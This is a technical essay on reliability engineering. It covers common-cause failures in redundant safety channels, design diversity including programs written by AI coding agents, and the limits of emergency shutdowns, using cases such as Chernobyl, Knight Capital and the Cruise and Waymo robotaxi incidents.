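The plant meets its requirement of no more than one rupture in 100,000 years if 5% of each channel's failures come from causes shared with the other channel, and just misses it if 10% do. Even at 1%, shared causes account for nine-tenths of the cases where both channels fail.

Nobody at the plant can measure the beta factor accurately enough to tell 5% from 10%. A channel tested once a year with a PFD of 1 in 1,000 breaks down about once in 500 years, so collecting 100 breakdowns would take 50,000 channel-years. If five of those 100 hit both channels, the 95% confidence interval for the beta factor would still run from 1.6% to 11%. The owner therefore has to use a figure from other plants, although it depends partly on how those plants design and maintain their equipment.

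A third channel of the same kind hardly helps. At a beta factor of 5%, it lowers the PFD only from 0.000051 to 0.000050, if every shared cause is taken to disable all three channels. That is slightly too pessimistic, since some shared causes would disable only two.

### Why separately written programs fail together

For software mistakes, the beta factor of two identical channels is 100%. Both run the same program, so both fail on the same input, as the two inertial units on Ariane 5 did. N-version programming tries to avoid this by having several teams write programs separately from one specification. The programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer.

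Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 mathematical model shows why programs written by separate teams still fail together, even if the teams never speak to each other. Its central idea is that some demands are harder to handle correctly than others (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*).

Let θ be the difficulty of a demand, meaning the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. The average of θ over the usage profile is the PFD of a typical program. Two separate teams both fail on a given demand with a probability of θ², so the PFD of the pair is the average of θ²:

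PFD of the pair = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. Otherwise the pair fails more often than it would under independence.

Suppose 1% of the demands on the vessel's trip are difficult, and each program has a 1 in 10 chance of failing on any of them and never fails on the other 99%. Each program then has a PFD of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Both fail together with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Once one program has failed, we know the demand is difficult, so the other program's chance of failing on it is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The pair uses up the vessel's whole budget and leaves nothing for the sensors and valves.

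In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. What is difficult with one method may be easy with another, so each method has its own difficulty function:

PFD of the pair = PFD of A × PFD of B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

If half of the difficult demands in the example are difficult for both methods, the pair fails on 1 demand in 20,000. If none are, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. Diversity can therefore help a great deal or very little, depending on a covariance that nobody knows for a particular pair.

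*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple reactor protection system. Researchers later switched the known faults on and off to see which pairs of faults made two programs fail together. In some pairs, one fault produced only false 1s and the other only false 0s, so the two programs were never wrong at the same time. Other pairs caused simultaneous failures far more often than chance would explain, although the faults had nothing in common.

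Error masking caused these coincidences. A program may produce a 1 if any of twenty conditions is true. A mistake that wrongly makes one condition true then changes the output only when the other nineteen are false. The inputs that meet this requirement are the same for every program written to that specification, so unrelated mistakes in different programs show up on the same inputs. If the correct output is 0 on only 1 input in 100, two such mistakes coincide about 100 times as often as they would if the failures were independent.

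Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, consider estimating the dependence between two programs, in order to correct for it, essentially as difficult as assessing the whole system as a black box. A black-box test is feasible for the logic of the vessel's trip. The engineers can run the 32-day bench test on both programs together and count a failure only if both fail, without assuming anything about independence. For a target of 1 in 10 million, the same test would take 87 years on one bench.

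### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases.

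Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Most of the programs rarely failed, and six never did. The average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when their individual failure rates predicted about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

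The distance between the universities did not help, since all the common faults the researchers had analysed by then involved programs from both. In one part of the task, a program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those occasions.

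In Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, voting still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for single programs to 0.00004 for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have given groups of three an average of about 0.000001. Anyone who had assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the failure rate of an average group almost fortyfold.

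The criticism came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They considered the programming casual, the acceptance test of 200 cases too small and the six-page specification too simple to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote flight control programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

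Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was a mistake, because a voter compares outputs and very different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA experiment had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. On the students' inexperience, they noted that one participant with more than ten years of professional programming had made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later analysed 20 programs from another experiment and also rejected independence.

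The reply is convincing on independence, but the strength of the dependence in other programs is much less certain. The launch specification combines many conditions with "or", which masks errors, and Bishop suspects that it may be close to a worst case in this respect. For the NASA programs, he reports that groups of three failed only 4 times less often than single programs, while the rates in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of 30. In a later flight control experiment with stricter development rules, the factor was about 13. An assessor who applies these results to another system could choose almost any factor between 4 and 30.

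Better programs also gain more from voting. Bishop considers the pessimistic case in which all faulty programs contain the same fault. If each program has a probability p of being free of faults, the probability that at least two of three are free of faults is p² × (3 − 2p). At p = 50%, this is also 50%, so voting gains nothing. At p = 90%, it is 97%, so voting reduces the risk by a factor of between three and four. Diversity therefore adds much only if each program is developed well.

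### Programs written by AI

Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, which has limited N-version programming to a few industries. AI coding agents, which can write, run and correct programs, have made extra versions cheap. Two studies from 2026 examine whether these versions fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the launch interceptor experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems with 23 AI models to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then run on a million random cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Across every possible group of three programs, majority voting reduced the average number of failures to 131,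 from 387 for single programs.

The average is misleading because the programs varied so much in reliability. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed and one failed 10,469 times. Without that one, the average for single programs drops to 173 failures. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting one bad program. A thousand more acceptance tests would almost certainly have exposed it, at much less cost than running three programs in every plant.

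Voting did not protect against a mistake that many of the programs shared. Under the specification, a program must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. It should find the smallest circle that contains them, but many programs calculated the circle through all three, which is far larger if the points lie almost in a line. Programs in all three languages and from several agent systems had this error, and the worst groups of three programs still failed on 419 cases.

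Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied 224 smaller tasks, programming contest problems that twelve models solved in five languages. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they measured how often a group's majority answer was right on every test for a problem. This happened 88% of the time for single programs, 90% for groups of three and 91% for groups of five. Groups of three achieved only 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and groups of five 44%. When one model wrote the whole group, the figures were 27% and 24%.

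Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the model's instructions hardly helped. Failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size allowed, which is discouraging for safety systems because they mostly act in unusual conditions. For one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but reading the programs showed that most of these came from the same mistaken shortcut.

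Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and the models they used are now well behind the best. Current models would solve more of the problems, but there is no reason to assume their remaining mistakes are independent. Even in this study, the best pair of models reached 0.97, while the strongest model alone reached 0.98. A buyer who is offered three AI-written programs and a voter should ask how they compare with the best single program after the same amount of extra testing.

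### One complex channel and one simple one

Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, proposed a way to avoid estimating how strongly two channels depend on each other. Channel A has all the functions the plant wants and is too complex for anyone to believe it has no faults. Channel B only brings the plant to a safe state, and is so simple that it may have no design faults. The engineers claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) for A, but for B they claim a probability that it is imperfect, meaning that its design makes it fail on at least one demand.

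The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the cautious assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives an upper limit:

PFD of the pair ≤ PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect

The probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because whether B is imperfect depends on its design and doesn't change from one demand to the next. A difficult demand makes A more likely to fail, but it cannot put a fault into B.

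The two channels also need different evidence. The engineers can test A on a few thousand demands. For B, they need a specification short enough to check against the hazard, a proof or complete analysis of the design, and tests with no failures. Littlewood remarks that one might believe a claim that a simple system never fails, but not a claim that it fails once in a billion hours. Anyone making the second claim accepts that the system has faults, and testing the claim would take hundreds of thousands of years.

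The method requires a safe state that either channel can reach alone, and the two channels may share very little equipment. The tests of A must follow the real usage profile and detect every failure. If a test or analysis during the final assessment finds a fault in B, Littlewood and Rushby require the engineers to replace the whole channel, because fixing that fault would not justify claiming again that B has none.

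Some causes can still defeat both channels, such as a safety requirement that is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for everything the channels have in common:

PFD of the pair ≤ C + PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, the limit British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With a PFD of 1 in 1,000 for A and a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the result is about 2 in 100,000. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with a 1 in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect, and gets 1.1 in 100,000. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect reduces the total by less than half, because C stays the same.

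The probability of imperfection is the least well-supported number. Nobody can measure it by testing one program, so it comes from expert judgement. Littlewood and Rushby say they "have little idea what values might be assessed in practice", and chose 1 in 100 as a very conservative example. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) derives such probabilities from failure-free tests, the developers' record and formal proof, but some of the results are very conservative. It also explores the weaker claim that a channel is "quasi-perfect", meaning that it fails extremely rarely, if at all.

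An assessor who prefers confidence levels can instead "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a result Littlewood derived with Andrey Povyakalo. If we are 95% confident that A's PFD is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so we can be 85% confident that the pair's PFD is below 1 in 100 million.

### The vessel with a simple second trip

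The vessel's owner could keep one computerised trip as channel A and replace the other with channel B, a pressure switch that releases the air holding a second vent valve shut. Channel B contains no software. Littlewood and Rushby leave hardware failures out of their formula for simplicity, but the owner has to include them because the vessel's valves can stick. Suppose A's design has a PFD of 1 in 1,000, each channel's hardware has the same PFD, and B's design has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect.

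| How both channels can fail on one demand | Probability |
|---|---|
| A mistake common to both, such as a wrong pressure limit | 0.00001 |
| A fails for any reason (0.002) and B's design is imperfect (0.01) | 0.00002 |
| A's design fails (0.001) and B's hardware fails (0.001) | 0.000001 |
| The hardware of both fails, with a beta factor of 5% | 0.000051 |
| Total | 0.000082 |

The vessel then ruptures about once in 122,000 years, which meets the requirement. At a beta factor of 10%, the total rises to 0.000132 and the vessel ruptures once in 76,000 years. The simple channel removes most of the doubt about software, but the result still depends on whether both valves can stick for the same reason. The owner would gain more from using a different type of valve for the second one than from further proof that the pressure switch is perfect.

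### Sizewell B

Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B reactor, in which one of them took part. Either of its two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it tests its own hardware extensively. The simpler secondary system is hard-wired and does not depend on software to work correctly.

As Littlewood reconstructs the argument, the assessors reached the required failure probability of 1 in 10 million by multiplying the primary system's 1 in 1,000 by 1 in 10,000 for the secondary one. They knew the systems might not fail independently, but they thought the secondary system was probably much better than 1 in 10,000 and that this would make up for any dependence.

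Littlewood objects that this balances the caution in one channel's figure against the dependence between channels, which is a very different thing. Nobody can say whether the caution is enough without knowing how large the dependence is, and that was the original unknown. He shows that the same two numbers give a sounder argument if the 1 in 10,000 is the probability that the secondary system's design is imperfect.

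Even this version supports 1 in 10 million only if almost nothing can defeat both systems. If C is 1 in 100,000, the total is at least a hundred times too high, however good the two systems are. Littlewood and Rushby think a C of 1 in 10 million could be plausible for two channels that share almost nothing, but that alone would use up the whole target. They leave open whether claims of such extreme reliability deserve scepticism or whether their own method is too crude to assess them. Scepticism seems safer for an assessor who has to decide now, because the failures C has to cover are mostly ones nobody has thought of.

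### What an assessor should check

The assessor's main task with any pair of channels is to look for what they share, beginning with the specification. In one experiment that Bishop reviews, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the programmers' own mistakes, while the mistakes in the specification looked like correct behaviour. Two teams given the same wrong pressure limit will both build a trip that opens too late. Bishop therefore suggests that diversity may make more sense at a higher level, with channels that do different things. Nuclear plants, for example, use protection channels that measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure.

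Sensors need the same scrutiny, as do the pipe that connects them to the vessel and the program that filters their readings. If two pressure sensors share one narrow pipe and it clogs, both keep showing the old pressure. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 accident to an Airbus A330 caused by a poor method of filtering false spikes out of sensor data, with no second, different program to back it up.

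The assessor should find out what happens to both channels when a power supply fails and when its voltage is too low. Two suppliers may buy the same valve or chip from one maker, so it is worth tracing parts past the supplier to the original maker.

The assessor should also ask who maintains the channels and when. If one technician calibrates both sensors on the same morning with the same faulty gauge, both will be wrong until the next test. Using different people and different days makes this less likely. Testing on different days also slightly reduces the chance that separate failures overlap. If two valves are tested on the same day each year, both are most likely to be stuck shortly before the test, and overlapping failures are a third more common than you would get by multiplying the valves' average probabilities of being stuck. If the tests are six months apart, overlapping failures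 are a sixth less common than that calculation gives.

Finally, redundant channels can depend on a voter, or whatever else chooses between them. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two fuel computers, and the one judged healthier was in control but could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device could detect the low fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. The vessel's two trips avoid this problem because each opens its own valve, so nothing has to choose between them.

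### False trips and extra parts

Letting either channel open the vent makes false trips more frequent. If each channel trips falsely once every five years, a plant with two channels shuts down unnecessarily once every two and a half years. Littlewood and Rushby count these false trips as part of the risk. A low demand rate does not reduce them, because they can happen at any time.

False trips also create real demands, because the plant has to start up again. Suppose the vessel's plant starts up four times a year and a third of its 0.1 demands a year occur during start-up. One extra start-up every five years then adds less than 2% to the demands. But a channel that tripped falsely once a month would double them, and operators would soon look for a way to switch it off.

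A third channel can solve this problem if the vent opens only when two of the three agree, as in Darlington's shutdown systems. At a beta factor of 5%, this arrangement has a PFD of 0.000053, slightly worse than the pair's 0.000051. The third channel therefore reduces interruptions without making the vessel safer, and it adds a voter that the owner must prove safe.

Two different channels also need two sets of specifications, spare parts and test procedures, and technicians who know both. The vessel's pressure switch keeps this cost low because little about it has to be proved. A second computerised trip from another supplier would need nearly as much evidence as the first, plus an estimate of how often the two fail together.

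## How much an emergency shutdown can be claimed to add

The vessel's control room has a red button that opens both vent valves and closes the inlet. The owner would like to claim that it adds some safety, since an operator could press it if both trips failed. The button and the trips are all emergency shutdowns, or kill switches, which are automatic or manual functions that stop a system to reach a safe state. How much any of them adds depends on everything that must happen between the first sign of danger and a harmless stop, and the switch itself is often the most reliable part of that process.

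### What has to go right

Suppose the pressure rises slowly and the operator has about ten minutes to act. The table lists what must be true for the button to prevent harm, and the chance of each condition if the ones above it hold. The chances are invented, apart from HSE's figure for operators.

| Condition | At the vessel | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| A safe state exists | The pressure falls once the vent is open | 1 |
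| Someone or something detects the danger | The high-pressure alarm sounds | 0.98 |
| Someone or something decides to act | The operator chooses to press the button | 0.9 |
| The action comes in time | The operator presses it early enough | 0.95 |
| The mechanism works | A vent valve opens | 0.999 |
| It reaches everything that matters | The inlet closes too | 0.99 |
| Stopping does no harm of its own | The escaping gas does not catch fire | 0.999 |

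Multiplying the seven chances gives 0.83, so the button fails to prevent harm about 17% of the time. If the plant had no trips, the button would reduce accidents from one in ten years to one in 58. A flawless valve would cut the failures only from 17.2% to 17.1%. An operator who failed to act one time in a hundred instead of one in ten would nearly halve them.

A redundant system fails only if all its channels fail, so the channels' chances of failure multiply. A shutdown fails if any one of its conditions fails, so the chances of success multiply and the chances of failure roughly add up. The reliability of the switch alone is therefore very little guide to the protection it gives. If the alarm detects only half of all dangerous rises, a switch that fails once in a million attempts saves the vessel 50% of the time, and one that fails once in a hundred saves it 49.5% of the time.

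The button adds even less as a backup to the two trips. In the calculation for the vessel with a simple second trip, more than half of the remaining risk came from hardware failures with a common cause in both channels. If such a failure leaves both vent valves stuck, a button that opens the same valves cannot help.

### Twenty seconds from alarm to rupture

If the inlet jams fully open, the pressure rises much faster. Suppose the vessel ruptures 20 seconds after the pressure passes the alarm threshold, which is also the trip's set point. Sensing and logic take 2 seconds, and the vent valve takes 6 to open far enough to stop the rise. An operator needs 30 seconds to hear the alarm, look at the screen, rule out a faulty gauge and press the button.

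| | Automatic trip | Operator with button |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and logic | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Deciding and pressing | none | 30 seconds |
| Valve | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Total | 8 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Time available | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |

The trip has 12 seconds to spare. The operator is 18 seconds late, so the owner cannot claim that the button adds any safety in this kind of emergency. If training halved the operator's time, the total would still be 23 seconds, which is too long. The operator would have to act within 12 seconds every time. An average of 10 seconds would not be enough, because many responses would take longer than 12.

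An earlier alarm would help. If the pressure rises steadily, the alarm threshold has to be nearly twice as far below the rupture pressure to give the operator 38 seconds. The threshold would then be closer to the normal range, so ordinary fluctuations would set off the alarm more often.

The trip may also need some of its spare time. If dirt slows the valve from 6 seconds to 19, the vent opens a second too late. The trip's program adds a further delay by averaging the pressure readings to suppress electrical noise. The 20 seconds is itself an assumption about how the plant runs. At plant B, a compressor surge takes the pressure to the vessel's limit in three seconds. Even a corrected program could not save that vessel, because the valve alone takes six. The owner would need something faster, such as a bursting disc, a thin plate that gives way at a set pressure.

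### What the machinery standards say

Under the safety standards for factory machines, an emergency stop counts for little. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, describes the emergency stop as "a complementary protective measure", which designers may not use as a substitute for guards or other safety functions. An earlier edition (ISO, 1996) already described it as a backup, for example for when something else fails. A stop button helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and can reach the button, whereas a guard keeps a worker's hand out of a press before anyone has noticed a danger.

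The standard's other rules cover several of the conditions in the table. A single human action must be enough to trigger the emergency stop, which must be available at all times. The stop must override the machine's other functions but not interfere with protective ones, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until someone resets the button by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

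ISO also requires that stopping create no additional hazards, and that nobody have to consider the effects before pressing the button. This removes a major reason to hesitate, but designers can achieve it only if stopping is harmless in every state the machine can be in. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

An emergency stop button may stop one section of a machine, the whole machine or a group of machines. *Safety of machinery*, iTeh Standards' summary of the standard, says that people at the button must be able to tell which. At Buncefield, the red button on the control room screen did not stop anything.

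IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes two kinds of emergency stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the machine's drives at once. A category 1 stop uses the drives to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts their power. A heavy flywheel may coast for minutes after its motor loses power, but a powered motor can stop it much sooner. ISO notes that some equipment may have to stay on during a stop, such as brakes and the magnetic chucks that hold a workpiece. If a chuck loses power while it is spinning, the workpiece can fly off.

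An emergency stop can also halt a machine's movement without switching off its electricity. *E-Stop*, a page by the safety-sensor maker Leuze, explains that a drive's controller may still have voltage after an emergency stop. An electrician who assumed that a stopped machine had no power could get a shock.

### Proof tests

A trip that acts once in ten years gives little sign between activations that it still works, so someone has to test it. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper from the SLAC particle accelerator laboratory in California, lists what such a proof test has to check, including the sensors, the set points, the logic, the response time, every path through redundant channels and any manual emergency stop. Technicians also have to confirm that the system is back in service afterwards. On the vessel, a test that checks only whether the vent valve opens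 would pass a valve that takes 19 seconds to open.

Frequent tests reveal a stuck valve sooner, but Carrone warns that testing too often makes human error more likely. Tests may also put the trip out of action for a while. Suppose a channel breaks down once in 500 years, and each test disables it for an hour while the plant keeps running. With a test every T years, the channel's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is

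PFD ≈ (0.002 × T ÷ 2) + (0.000114 ÷ T)

The first term covers undiscovered breakdowns, and the second covers the hours spent testing, since one hour is 0.000114 of a year.

| Time between tests | Undiscovered breakdowns | Time spent testing | PFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00100 | 0.00011 | 0.00111 |
| 6 months | 0.00050 | 0.00023 | 0.00073 |
| 3 months | 0.00025 | 0.00046 | 0.00071 |
| 1 month | 0.00008 | 0.00137 | 0.00145 |

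Monthly tests are worse than yearly ones in this example. The owner can avoid the cost in the third column by testing while the plant is shut down.

Mistakes during tests also raise the PFD. If technicians forget to put the channel back in service after one test in 1,000, and the next test reveals the mistake, the channel is out of service for a thousandth of the time, however often they test. That adds 0.001 to the PFD, which more than doubles the best figure in the table. The missing padlock on Buncefield's independent switch had a similar effect.

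### False trips

Many trips, like the vessel's spring-opened vent, act when they lose power, a design that Carrone calls "de-energize-to-trip". A brief power failure can therefore stop a process that is running normally. Lowering the set point also causes more unnecessary trips, though it gains time.

Suppose the vessel's trip activates falsely once a year. With 0.1 real demands a year, ten of every eleven trips are false. These false trips don't change how well the automatic trip handles a real demand, but they do change how an operator with a button responds. After ten false alarms, most people will check the gauge before they press the button, and on this vessel they don't have time to check. False alarms therefore reduce the credit for a manual shutdown much more than for an automatic one.

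Each trip also releases gas that could catch fire. If one release in 1,000 ignites, 1.1 trips a year cause a fire about once in 900 years, whereas the owner accepts a rupture only once in 100,000 years. The two accidents may not be equally bad, but with a gap this large the owner should pipe the gas somewhere safe or make false trips much rarer.

False trips also reduce production. Carrone points out that a facility cannot run more of the time than the safety system it depends on.

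### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor was testing a power supply for use if the plant lost outside electricity. Near the end of the test, the emergency shutdown system began to insert the control and safety rods. Seconds later the reactor was destroyed, and the shutdown had probably made the accident worse.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains how inserting the control rods could speed up the chain reaction. Most rods had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a length of graphite. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so when the rod came down and the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core, the chain reaction there sped up before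 the absorbing section arrived. Full insertion took 18 seconds.

The advisory group considers this effect "probably a decisive contributory factor", but says it is not certain what started the power surge. Falling coolant flow probably contributed too. The group thinks it does not matter whether the rods were the final cause, because the flaw existed and could have caused the accident.

Engineers had discovered the flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and said that changes would follow, but he made none. According to the IAEA report, many people seem to have believed that the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur. Those conditions occurred in almost every detail during the test, when nearly all the rods were fully raised. A proof test with the rods starting in a more usual position could have shown them working well,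 so an assessor should ask whether a shutdown works from the states in which someone is most likely to need it.

The advisory group's first report, in 1986, said that an automatic trip the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor. The 1992 report withdrew this claim and said the trip might well have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier.

The rods also had conflicting uses. Operators used them to regulate the power and spread it evenly through the core, but needed the same rods for an emergency shutdown. The crew raised them to keep the reactor running, which used up the margin for stopping it. A computer 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate how much margin was left, and the operators probably did not know the figure during the critical part of the test. Darlington's separate shutdown systems avoid this conflict.

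After the accident, engineers replaced the rods in reactors of this type and reduced the insertion time to 12 seconds. They also added a system of 24 rods that takes effect in less than 2.5 seconds. The advisory group found it unacceptable that the original design had relied on quick action by operators.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, could have reached a safe state by disconnecting its trading system from the market. On 1 August 2012, the firm took 45 minutes to stop the system and lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, the SEC, describes what happened.

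A technician had copied new software to only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent out orders without tracking how many shares it had already traded, and the system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these as alerts and staff generally did not read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring program gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

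Knight had no procedure to guide staff in such an incident, so its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and these then malfunctioned in the same way as the eighth. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

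Guidance would have helped, but at the average rate Knight would still have lost about $50 million if it had taken five minutes to decide. The account's $2 million limit was not linked to any automatic control. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, and if these grew at an even pace, they exceeded the limit within a second. Only an automatic stop could have acted that quickly. Knight already had one in another trading group, where it shut down some strategies when losses exceeded a limit.

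### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late, hit her and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then started moving again about a twentieth of a second later with her trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

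Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs these events from several timelines in reports that Cruise commissioned. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and, as a safety measure, began pulling over to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman explains that the term only means a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car might have gone on for 100 feet, but the software detected that a wheel was slipping and stopped the car.

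When the Cruise taxi first stopped, it was already in a safer state than the one it was trying to reach. Sakharov (2026) argues in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a paper about particle accelerators, that safety depends on the transitions between states as well as on the states themselves. The taxi's move to the kerb was unsafe, though the kerb itself may have been perfectly safe.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that the car could have waited for remote staff to confirm it was safe to move. This would have prevented the dragging. But a car that waits for permission blocks the road until somebody answers, which can take a long time if many cars are waiting.

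### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency to a state regulator, repeats Waymo's disclosure that it had 829 cars in the affected area and that they stopped for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions.

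In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it. But one stopped car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters on two calls, one of them to the substation itself.

It is reasonable for one car to stop at a dark junction and ask for help, but this works badly when hundreds do so at once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at a city hearing in March 2026 Waymo blamed a surge in requests for remote assistance. If each of the 1,593 stops had needed three minutes of one person's time, the total would have been about 80 hours. City dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, mostly on hold. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also affected mobile phone networks and exposed the risk of cars losing contact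 with remote staff.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending the service could prevent new rides, but it did not clear cars already stopped in the road. The SFMTA has its own interests in the dispute, and it admits that it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut using its records. The evidence of delays to the ambulance and the fire crews is more specific because it comes from the fire department's dispatch records.

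More than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside because the doors would not open or because they were afraid to step into traffic. This account comes from *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on a curiosities website that cites the Wuhan traffic police. The cause was still unclear when the article appeared. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic again on 4 July 2026.

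Anyone who claims that stopping is safe for a fleet therefore has to consider what happens if the whole fleet stops. A record of single cars that stopped without causing harm is little evidence about that case, because emergency vehicles can usually drive around one car.

### Systems that must keep working

An aircraft in flight has no switch that makes it safe, because its nearest safe state is on a runway that may be two hours away. Pilots can shut down a burning engine only because the aircraft can fly on another one. The cutout switches of the 737 MAX stopped the faulty stabilizer movement, but the crew still had to fly an aircraft that was already out of trim.

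Shutting down one part can also mislead the rest of the system. Carrone explains that when Ariane 5's guidance units shut down in flight, one of them sent diagnostic data. The main computer interpreted this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct an error that did not exist.

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but its fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of the heat at full power. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, this is about 180 megawatts. Cooling therefore has to continue long after a successful shutdown. The reactors operating at Fukushima shut down but then lost cooling.

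Engineers have to judge a function that must keep running, such as cooling after a shutdown, by its probability of failure over the whole time it is needed. If cooling has to work for 1,000 hours and fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour, it fails after about 1 shutdown in 100. If the shutdown system fails on 1 demand in 10,000, making that system more reliable would hardly reduce the total risk.

### Where an automatic trip deserves credit

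The vessel's trip has few of these problems. A single measurement is enough to detect the danger, opening one valve puts the vessel in its safe state, a spring opens that valve without power, and nobody has to make a decision. Some of the most trusted protections are just as simple, such as the ratchet Carrone mentions, which keeps a lift from falling if its cable breaks.

Automatic trips also work in far more complicated machines, provided the decision to stop is simple. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, protons travel around a 26.7-kilometre ring in less than a ten-thousandth of a second, and a stray beam can damage the machine long before a person could react. Automatic systems abort the beam when conditions approach a limit. ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors, has a safety system that can put its equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls. Sakharov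 argues that such protection allows more demanding experiments.

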